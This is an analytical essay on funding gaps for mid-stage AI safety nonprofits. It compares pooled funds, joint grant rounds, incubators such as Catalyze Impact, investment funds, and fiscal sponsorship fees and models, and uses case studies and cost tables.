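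AI companies supply much of the money for two other pooled funds. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Meridian Institute, which first managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it would wind down. Trouble at a pooled fund's administrator can therefore disrupt the fund even when its donors are still willing to pay.

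The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a research fund with £27 million from governments, companies and donors. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and AISTOF is also a partner. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that grants are usually £50,000 to £1 million and that OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects are selected. Even so, an organization that evaluates OpenAI's models might prefer not to apply.

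The table compares these grants with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's and with those of a consortium of nuclear-risk funders, whose results come from Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026):

| Fund or round | Applications | Grants | Success rate | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | Over 200 after screening | 115 | Under 58% | $549,000 |
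| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | Under 8% | At most £450,000 |
| Nuclear consortium, first open call | Nearly 500 | 12 | About 2% | $453,000 |

The Alignment Project's true average may be lower than the figure given, because its first 60 grantees may not have received all of its money. The success rates aren't comparable, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already screened out weaker applicants. Still, pooled funds can clearly make mid-sized grants. But the Alignment Project and the nuclear consortium both paid for projects, which helps less with salaries and rent.

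Pooled funds don't always help mid-stage organizations. The Audacious Project brings wealthy families together to hear pitches and decide how much to give. AP's *TED's Audacious Project raised $1B from donors in 2 days* (2026) reports that 35 families committed $1.03 billion to more than a dozen nonprofits in October 2025, an average of somewhat less than $80 million per nonprofit. Donors must be willing to commit at least $10 million to a round, and the selection took more than a year. That process is too demanding to make sense for an $800,000 grant.

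Members of a funding circle review applications together, but unlike in a managed fund, each member decides what to give. Examples include the Global Health Funding Circle and Meta Charity Funders, which supports organizations that help other charities do their work. Meta Charity Funders has been reluctant to become anyone's long-term funder, which is understandable because a circle can't promise next year's money when any member may leave. For a mid-stage organization, a circle is therefore useful for a first grant or a temporary shortfall but a poor way to fund permanent staff.

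### Shared reviews and shared risk

Habryka estimates that a funder who chooses organizations directly through Lightcone Commons would spend about 50 hours on a round. A funder who instead reads other people's evaluations and chooses whom to trust needs about 10 hours, and one who brings an evaluator they already trust can finish in two or three.

With few funders, though, the evaluators' own work offsets much or all of the time saved. The eight funders on the first-round list would need 400 hours in total if they all chose organizations directly, and 80 if they relied on evaluators. But Habryka asks new evaluators for at least 60 hours in their first round, and seven had agreed to take part when he announced it, which brings the total with evaluators to at least 500 hours. In later rounds each evaluator needs only about 20 hours, so the total falls to about 220. The saving also grows with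 the number of funders, because an evaluation takes no longer to write for 50 readers than for eight.

Applicants also save time, since an organization could raise $800,000 from eight funders without writing a separate proposal for each. The application has four questions, and the evaluators also see recent applications to Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund.

Sharing the cost also limits how much each donor loses if an organization fails. If an $800,000 organization collapses, a fund with a $1 million budget that paid for it alone loses most of its year's money, while a first-round funder who split the cost loses about 3 percent. Small donors can therefore support organizations that would otherwise be too big for them.

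Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to Shapira. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. He asks how likely it is that the value or revenue of the leading AI companies will fall by about 80 percent within two years. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude but would have guessed higher.

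If such a fall made both men cut their giving by 80 percent, the planned total for the first Lightcone round would drop from $24.3 million to $12.3 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which relies entirely on the two of them, would drop from $63 million to less than $13 million. Pooling their money doesn't protect grantees if both men lose money at the same time. Another of Chen's commenters thought this might matter less than it seems, because AI safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

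### Evaluators who know each other

Zvi worries that new donors will give to bureaucratic regranting organizations that make "correlated mistakes", and hopes the S-process will do better. One advantage is that Lightcone Commons gives nobody a veto, so an organization needs only one supporter with enough money to direct. In the example, the newsletter got everything it asked for although Ravi ranked it last, because Sara had money of her own to direct. A committee that averaged their scores would have ranked it third.

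But the evaluators are not very independent. Among the seven confirmed at launch, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Habryka and Caleb Parikh have worked on the Long-Term Future Fund. Zvi evaluates for both joint rounds, which also share Tallinn and Moskovitz as funders. An organization that fails in one round may therefore face some of the same evaluators or donors in the other.

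The best evaluators tend to have a stake in the field they are judging. Yafah Edelman is a senior executive at Epoch AI. Parikh recommends grants and also runs two of the funds on the first-round list. Zvi advises wealthy donors on where to give while helping to raise money for Balsa Research, which studies American shipping law and wants $650,000 this season. Other participants can usually read an evaluator's ranking and object to it, which helps, though not much when the evaluator sincerely prefers the kind of work they do themselves.

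The evaluators' fee creates a milder conflict of interest. Evaluators earn more when funders send more money through them, so they have a reason to build a good reputation, but also to overstate their confidence and to avoid advising a funder to give less this year.

Joint rounds also do little to lengthen grants. A funder who locks in a decision on Lightcone Commons must pay within two months or be excluded from all future rounds, so a grantee can rely on the money it has been promised. It can't rely on getting more the next year, because funders can leave whenever they like. A group can ask for two years of funding at once, but an evaluator looking for the best use of the next dollar will often choose to cover another applicant's first year of salaries over that group's second, because the first-year money is needed now.

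### A dedicated mid-stage fund for AI safety

Unlike joint rounds, a fund for mid-stage organizations could offer general support for two or three years and a team whose job is to know these groups. If it gave 20 organizations $750,000 each per year, it would spend $15 million annually. At the Long-Term Future Fund's old acceptance rate of 30 percent, 20 grants would require about 67 reviews. At three days each, the reviews would take about 200 working days, or most of one person's year. Two employees costing $200,000 each would add less than 3 percent to the cost of the grants.

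The commitments are harder to afford. Promising all 20 organizations three years of support would cost $45 million, as much as the first round of Lightcone Commons. The fund could promise less, for example $30 million to cover the full first year and half of each of the next two. The organizations would have some security and still have to convince other donors.

The fund would also need to avoid becoming a last resort. If it considered organizations only after the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons had rejected them, its applicants would be weaker than average. It should consider organizations at the same time as other funders and ask why any earlier applications were rejected.

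The main objection to a new fund is that the joint rounds may already be filling the mid-stage gap. The S-process has no minimum or maximum that would exclude an $800,000 request. If Tallinn and Moskovitz paid for the new fund, much of its money might come out of those rounds. The fund would add new opinions only if its staff came from outside the small group who already advise both men.

A cheaper first step would be to sponsor a mid-stage fund inside Lightcone Commons. Ought, a research nonprofit, already sponsors an Epistemics Fund there, whose applicants also enter the standard round. On the same terms, a donor could put up $10 million for organizations between two and five years old that need general support, and choose an evaluator to specialize in them. Other funders who liked the same groups would share the cost, so the money would go further. But they might also wait for the sponsor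 to pay, just as funders already wait for one another.

The sponsor could start with groups that evaluators have already examined. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives other donors the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations beyond the amount Tallinn was funding. An updated list of mid-stage organizations would save the new evaluator months of work.

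The sponsored fund could also keep the complete record of requests, scores and awards needed to test for a gap, and a year of quarterly rounds might provide enough cases. If mid-sized requests did no worse than others, the donor could stop, and would still have funded about 13 organizations for a year. If they did worse, a separate fund with longer grants would be easier to justify, especially to donors who are not already paying for the two joint rounds.

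## Incubators and fiscal sponsors

Incubators help founders start an organization, and fiscal sponsors lend a project their charitable status and handle its accounts, payroll and taxes. Both are most useful early on, and they mostly provide this kind of help rather than the money a mid-stage fund would give.

### From application to first money at Catalyze Impact

Catalyze Impact is a nonprofit that incubates AI safety organizations. In 2023 it asked for $635,000 to run a three-month program for up to 20 people, according to its *AI safety research organization incubator*. More than half was meant to cover participants' accommodation in London, stipends and travel. By spring 2024 Catalyze Impact had raised about $130,000, a fifth of its target, and was planning a reduced version of the program.

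Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program* described a program open to people who had a plan for a research organization or were willing to join someone else's. Applicants could have technical research skills, experience running things, or both. In November and December 2024, participants worked together online on small projects to find out whether they wanted to start an organization together. Catalyze then decided which founders were ready for the second phase in London in January, where they worked full-time on their organizations, met mentors and prepared to raise money. Anyone who needed a stipend could ask for one.

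The first money came from a group of donors that Catalyze had assembled. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* invited donors who could give at least $15,000 a year and scheduled a round for February 2025. Members would see three to six proposals per round and spend two to ten hours on it. They could choose for themselves or leave the choice to experts. The network aimed to give each organization around $50,000 to $300,000. If each donor gave the minimum, it would take ten donors to fund one $150,000 grant and 60 to fund six.

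Over 200 people applied to the program, and 11 organizations came out of it. In March 2025, Catalyze Impact published what each of them was looking for:

| Organization | Work | Money sought | First money reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Testing safeguards against AI systems that try to subvert them | $400,000 | $15,000 |
| Lyra Research and a company in stealth, later merged as Coordinal Research | Automating safety research | $100,000 and $400,000 | $110,000 |
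| TamperSec | Tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware | Up to $1.5M, plus $500,000 for a transparency project | Backing from several funders, no figure |
| Netholabs | Brain emulation | Investment, no figure | No figure |
| More Light | Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies | $700,000 | No figure |
| Luthien | Tools for controlling AI systems in use | $500,000 | Nearly $190,000 |
| Live Theory | New research methods | $100,000–$500,000 | No figure |
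| Anchor Research | Testing AI agents over days or weeks | $50,000–$200,000 | No figure |
| Aintelope | Alignment based on biology | $475,000 | No figure |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for staff at AI companies | $264,000 for six months, $532,000 for a year | Seed money for a communications project, no figure |

Most of these requests exceeded the network's $300,000 limit, so an organization leaving an incubator may need a mid-sized grant immediately, before it has the track record of a mid-stage organization. Luthien, the most successful of the three with a published total, had raised less than 40% of what it sought. Catalyze picked those three as promising examples, so the others probably did worse on average, though some may have raised money that Catalyze didn't mention.

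Catalyze Impact hoped that at least 30 percent of its organizations, or four of 11, would each raise more than $1 million within a year. The published totals are all far lower, but they date from the first few months. Participants estimated that the program had sped up their work by about 11 months on average. In September 2025, Catalyze described the graduates as working on problems from AI control to hardware security but did not say how many had raised more money or shut down, and at least one has since shut down.

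### Coordinal Research

Ronak Mehta, who founded Lyra Research, joined Catalyze after leaving a job as a machine learning engineer. He and his first co-founder parted in January 2025. He and another participant, Jacques Thibodeau, then merged their projects. They wanted to build a system that would take a description of a safety experiment, write the code, run it and report the results.

Coordinal Research's first public appeal asked for a small minimum, mainly to pay for computing, and a larger sum that would cover six months of salaries. It was confident it could persuade larger funders within three months once it had something to show. But Mehta recalls that its grant applications in the first half of 2025 all failed. It had worked on pitches for Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute and ARIA, a British government research agency.

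The first large sum came in April from a funder who had turned both founders down when they pitched at Catalyze. Someone at a shared office reintroduced them, and Mehta spent three hours on one email. This led to an investment of $125,000. (Catalyze's figure of $110,000 may leave out some smaller backers.) More than half of a sum that size would go to computing and contractors, and Mehta estimates that the rest would cover two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most six months.

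Thibodeau left in October 2025. Mehta worked with a third co-founder for a few months, then carried on alone. He spent about $30,000 on computing to improve his system's score on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering. The average score rose from 0.55 to 1.62, where 1 matches METR's reference solution. But a friend who tried the product couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta sent Coefficient Giving a $1 million budget for the next year, eight times the size of his first investment. Coefficient declined in April 2026, citing a lack of research experience, and he wound the organization down.

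Coordinal is a poor example of the mid-stage gap because it never established itself. The reason Coefficient gave was unrelated to the size of the budget, and Mehta lists many other problems. He tried to do several people's jobs and showed his work to others too late, and AI companies released tools that replaced parts of his own.

His most useful observation is that grants too small for the work can do net harm. If a project needs $500,000 to produce anything useful, a founder with $125,000 can spend a year on it and still have nothing to show the next funder. Mehta was also using up about $5,000 a month of his savings while he waited for answers. A high funding minimum on Manifund would prevent such underfunding, since the founder would get either enough to do the work or nothing. But a founder who expects larger funders to arrive soon has a strong reason to set a low minimum, as Coordinal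 did.

### Halcyon Futures, Seldon Lab and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund

Halcyon Futures looks for people with successful careers in business, technology or policy and helps them start something new. It is a nonprofit and a venture capital firm. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* that in two years it helped launch more than 20 organizations and companies, which have since raised over $300 million. That is an average of about $15 million each, though a few large companies could account for most of it.

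Halcyon's own grants have been much smaller. Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc* lists three in 2024, totaling $185,000, although Halcyon now offers new nonprofits up to $3 million. People with strong careers and good connections can often raise money without an incubator, so the $300 million is better evidence of whom Halcyon chooses than of how much it helps them. A promising researcher without that background would probably benefit more from Catalyze.

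Seldon Lab, the for-profit sister of Apart Research, runs a 12-week program for companies working on AI security and assurance (checking that AI systems are safe). It planned a second group of five to ten teams in San Francisco from January to April 2026. Backers of that round would buy a future stake in Seldon itself, with Manifund as fiscal sponsor. Any profit would go to the backer's Manifund account.

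The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund invests in startups that build safety tools. According to the listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, it invests $100,000 in each startup, offers weekly meetings with the investor Geoff Ralston and introduces founders to larger investors. The investment is a "simple agreement for future equity", or SAFE, which means the startup gets the money now and the fund gets shares when the startup next sells shares at an agreed price.

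The fund's agreement has a $10 million cap, which limits the price it pays for those shares. Leaving aside the finer terms, the cap works like this:

| Value of the startup when it next sells shares | Value used for the fund's shares | Fund's stake before the new investors buy in |
|---|---|---|
| $5M | $5M | 2% |
| $10M | $10M | 1% |
| $20M | $10M | 1% |
| $50M | $10M | 1% |

Without the cap, the fund's stake would be only 0.5 percent if the startup were valued at $20 million and 0.2 percent at $50 million. A SAFE is not a loan, so the startup pays no interest and has no repayment date. If the startup fails, the fund usually loses its money.

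The fund can't help charities, and a company needs something customers will buy to qualify. Mehta took part in an accelerator called 50/50 and found that most safety work that can attract investors is security software for businesses. For startups that qualify, the introductions may be more useful than the money, because they help directly with the next stage of funding.

In March 2026, the *Funding* directory listed Halcyon and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund as open to applications, and Catalyze and Seldon as closed.

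### The case against more incubators

The incubator Charity Entrepreneurship often hears from people who want to copy its model and usually discourages them. It argues that new charities can already find initial funding, so another incubator would mostly increase the number of charities competing for mid-stage grants.

Catalyze, a small incubator, produced more demand for funding than the Long-Term Future Fund, a leading small fund, could have met. Nine of Catalyze's 11 graduates gave figures for nonprofit grants or mixed funding, and together they sought between $3 million and $3.8 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away $1.2 million in all of 2025. Apart Research was seeking almost $1 million that same spring. Some of the nine wanted investment as well as donations, so not all of this demand was direct competition for donations.

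The second part of the objection is that the top 20 percent of founders produce most of the impact. Charity Entrepreneurship can predict fairly well who they will be when it selects applicants. It guesses that training 50 founders a year rather than 30 might raise the total impact by only 20 percent, even if the extra 20 were as good as the 20 it already accepts outside its top 10. On those numbers, each extra founder does about 30 percent as much good as the average existing one:

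| | Existing 30 founders | Extra 20 founders |
|---|---|---|
| Total impact | 100 | 20 |
| Impact per founder | 3.3 | 1 |

The extra founders could still be worth supporting. If each charity costs donors the same, the extra ones meet the funding bar as long as the existing ones do at least 3.3 times as much good per dollar as it requires. But the extra charities would also compete with the best ones for grants. If funders can't tell them apart, some money will go to the weaker charities and some of the best will run short.

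Charity Entrepreneurship thinks the results are so uneven because a charity has to get many decisions right. A charity with good founders and a good idea can still fail by starting in the wrong country. It therefore advises incubators to take few organizations and support them for three years rather than three months. It also warns that an incubator can use up the mid-stage money its own graduates will need.

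A for-profit incubator can afford to be less selective, because one very valuable startup can pay for many failures.

### Whether later funders need more candidates

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, argued the opposite when he made a grant to Catalyze from his Manifund budget. He said that many MATS alumni wanted to found organizations but had never run one and didn't know suitable co-founders. He argued that new organizations could employ researchers from the training programs and try approaches that existing groups neglected. He also worried that there might be too few experienced researchers to lead them, and advised Catalyze to start with a small trial. Kidd had a stake in Catalyze's success, because he was an unpaid adviser to it and funders may judge MATS partly by what its alumni achieve.

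Funders will also need organizations to fund in a few years. Manifund expected much more money from the staff of AI companies in 2026 but saw "a lack of good opportunities". This fits EA Funds' argument that new groups have to start before the large donations arrive. Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy careers in Europe, is piloting an incubator because it thinks the continent has too few organizations working on AI governance.

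Even Ambitious Impact, Charity Entrepreneurship's parent organization, has been expanding. In *AIM is hiring!* (2025), it said that it planned to help launch more than 20 organizations in 2026, about twice its earlier rate, and that it was limited by people and ideas rather than funding. This is consistent with the older argument, since launching a charity requires only initial funding. But based on budget figures Charity Entrepreneurship once gave, 20 new charities a year would eventually need about $40 million a year for their second to fifth years.

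The case for more AI safety organizations is stronger in late 2026 than it was in early 2025 because funders have more to give, but it depends on who the founders are. Coefficient already has a call for founders that offers grants of $200,000 and up, and it turned Coordinal down for lack of research experience. An incubator might relieve a shortage if it persuades an experienced researcher to leave a secure job, but it won't if it produces more organizations like those funders already reject.

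### How fiscal sponsorship works

Many foundations and donor-advised funds give only to registered charities, and registering one takes time and money. A fiscal sponsor is already registered, so a project can start work under its name. Two forms are common in the United States. Lawyers call them Model A and Model C:

| | Model A, or comprehensive | Model C, or pre-approved grant |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position of the project | Part of the sponsor | Usually a separate organization |
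| Who receives the donation | The sponsor, which spends it on the project | The sponsor, which grants it on to the project |
| Who employs the staff | The sponsor | The project |
| Who bears liability for the work | The sponsor | Mainly the project |
| Who keeps the accounts and files the taxes | The sponsor | The project, though the sponsor must account for its own grants |

Suppose a foundation gives $100,000 to two researchers under Model A, and the sponsor charges 7 percent. The foundation pays the sponsor, which keeps $7,000 and sets aside $93,000 for the project. The sponsor hires the researchers, pays their salaries and expenses from that sum, and reports to the foundation. The researchers decide what to study, but the sponsor is responsible for how they spend the money and can refuse a purchase that breaks its rules.

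Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that, under Model A, the sponsor's fee, here 7 percent, is a transfer between two funds inside one charity. The sponsor legally controls the money, which may surprise a director who thinks of it as a hired bookkeeper. The sponsor may also control the research. Under Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), for instance, anything a project creates belongs to the sponsor unless the parties agree otherwise in writing.

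Sponsors have good reason to be careful, because a lawsuit over one project can threaten the sponsor and every other project it hosts. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, whose author works for a sponsor, makes this point and says that such caution can slow down hiring, travel and spending. It also says a project should settle well in advance how it will become independent.

The sponsor's charitable status also limits political work. Ashgro's *FAQs* explains that its projects can't support candidates for office and can do only a limited amount to influence legislation. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for particular laws, would have been a bad fit.

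An organization can grow while it has a fiscal sponsor. FAR.AI began under one sponsor, and Apollo Research stayed with another until it had dozens of staff. Ashgro, which specializes in AI safety, has hosted Apart Research, Timaeus and Kairos. Ashgro's income rose from $75,000 in 2022 to $2.1 million in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro*, though most of that money belonged to the projects it sponsored.

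### What sponsors charge

When Apart Research appealed for money in 2025, its budget included $47,600 for Ashgro's accounting, legal support and charitable status. That was 5 percent of the $954,800 total, the bottom of Ashgro's usual range. Other sponsors would have charged the same organization more:

| Sponsor | Fee | Approximate cost on Apart's budget | Smallest project accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
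| Ashgro | 5–10% of revenue | $48,000–$95,000 | No figure |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | $67,000 | $100,000 a year in spending |
| Educopia, Model C | 10% of revenue | $95,000 | $150,000 a year in revenue |
| Educopia, Model A | 15% of revenue | $143,000 | $150,000 a year in revenue |

The figures for Convergence, which also does its own research on AI, come from Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. Educopia's come from its *Fiscal Sponsorship* and apply to projects that joined after June 2026. Together, these figures span most of the usual American range of 5 to 15 percent given in Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). A higher fee may buy more help, so the cheapest sponsor is not always the best value.

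The fee matters more when grants are restricted. If a funder caps overhead at 10 percent of a grant and counts the sponsor's fee toward the cap, a 7 percent fee on a $100,000 grant leaves $3,000 for rent, fundraising and the director's salary. A 15 percent fee would exceed the cap by itself.

### When an organization's own staff become cheaper

Because a fiscal sponsor's fee grows with the budget and an accountant's salary does not, it eventually becomes cheaper for a growing organization to register as a charity and run its own finances. A reasonable guess for the cost of one finance and operations hire is $86,400, the average Apart budgeted for each member of staff.

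An independent charity also has to buy things that the fee would have covered. Code for Science & Society's *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees*, for example, lists monthly financial reports and a yearly audit by an outside accountant among its services. The next table assumes $30,000 a year for an audit, legal advice and software, which is an invented figure. It shows the budget at which running things in-house costs the same as the fee:

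| In-house arrangement | Yearly cost | Break-even at a 5% fee | At 7% | At 10% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-time help | $73,200 | $1.46M | $1.05M | $732,000 | $488,000 |
| One full-time hire | $116,400 | $2.33M | $1.66M | $1.16M | $776,000 |
| Two full-time hires | $202,800 | $4.06M | $2.90M | $2.03M | $1.35M |

At Ashgro's lowest rate, an organization that left and made one full-time hire would save money only if its budget exceeded $2.3 million, which is above the mid-stage range. At Educopia's 15 percent rate, the threshold is $776,000. Most mid-stage organizations should stay with a cheap sponsor and consider leaving an expensive one. This calculation makes sponsorship look slightly better than it is, because a sponsored organization still needs someone to approve expenses and plan its budget.

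Half-time help may be the best choice for an independent organization in the lower part of the range. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* argues that 500 hours each from specialists in compliance, finance, personnel and recruitment are usually better than 2,000 hours from one generalist. The author's employer sells such services, but the argument is sensible because few people are good at both tax law and hiring. Jitasa, a bookkeeping firm, has more than 300 employees for over 1,500 nonprofits, or about one for every five.

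Very small projects may not need a sponsor either. A reader of the same essay notes that an American group expecting $50,000 a year or less can apply for charitable status on a short form and usually gets an answer within a few months.

Besides cost, an organization might leave a sponsor to own its research, sign contracts faster or avoid being limited by the sponsor's caution. Leaving takes work, since staff need new contracts and funders may have to approve the transfer of their grants.

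### Shared offices and operations

Some groups sell these services separately. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, combines fiscal sponsorship with help in finance, recruitment and events (*Special Projects*). Anti Entropy's SparkWell gives a project a temporary home while it tests an idea and, according to *Founder Toolkit* (2026), aims to launch the project as an independent organization. According to a comment on *Announcing SparkWell*, Impact Ops suits founders who have already decided to set up on their own, or who have done so and want to outsource some of the work.

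Many groups spend more on offices than on fiscal sponsorship. Catalyze's 2023 budget included $41,000 for two months of office and event space in London for up to 20 participants, or about $1,000 per person a month. At that rate, a ten-person organization would pay about $123,000 a year. FAR.AI's Berkeley office seems to cost about the same per person. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.7 million over three years, or about $14,000 a year for each of the 40 members it had in late 2023. Both figures are rough because Catalyze's included event space and the grant may have covered only part of FAR.AI's costs.

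Working from home would save most of this money, but a shared office brings people into contact with funders and possible colleagues. More than 200 people from dozens of AI safety organizations use Constellation's shared office in Berkeley each week, according to Constellation's *Talent Mobilization Program Manager*. Coordinal got its $125,000 through an introduction at a shared office, after a formal pitch to the same funder had failed.

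### How much this helps in the middle years

The savings are small compared with a payroll. An organization that spends $750,000 a year would save $60,000, slightly less than one month's spending, by moving from a sponsor that charges 15 percent to one that charges 7 percent. Giving up an office for ten people would save about two more months' spending. Together, these savings could keep the organization open until a late grant decision arrives, but it would still need a grant.

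Fiscal sponsorship makes some grants possible, such as those from donor-advised funds and Coefficient's larger grants for founders. It helps most with an organization's first grant or two. By its third year, an organization usually has a sponsor or its own charitable status, and funders who turn it down do so for reasons other than its legal status.

Incubators could do more for organizations in their middle years if they kept some of their money for later. By Charity Entrepreneurship's figures, a charity's first three years cost $800,000, including $150,000 for the first. With $3.2 million, an incubator could pay for the first year of 21 charities, or for all three years of four. It could also start ten for $1.5 million, then spend $1.3 million on the second and third years of the best two. This last plan would leave $400,000 and let the incubator see a year of results before choosing. AI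 safety organizations often cost more than this, so the same money would support fewer of them. The two that the incubator kept funding would also each need more than $500,000 from somebody else when they reached their fourth year.
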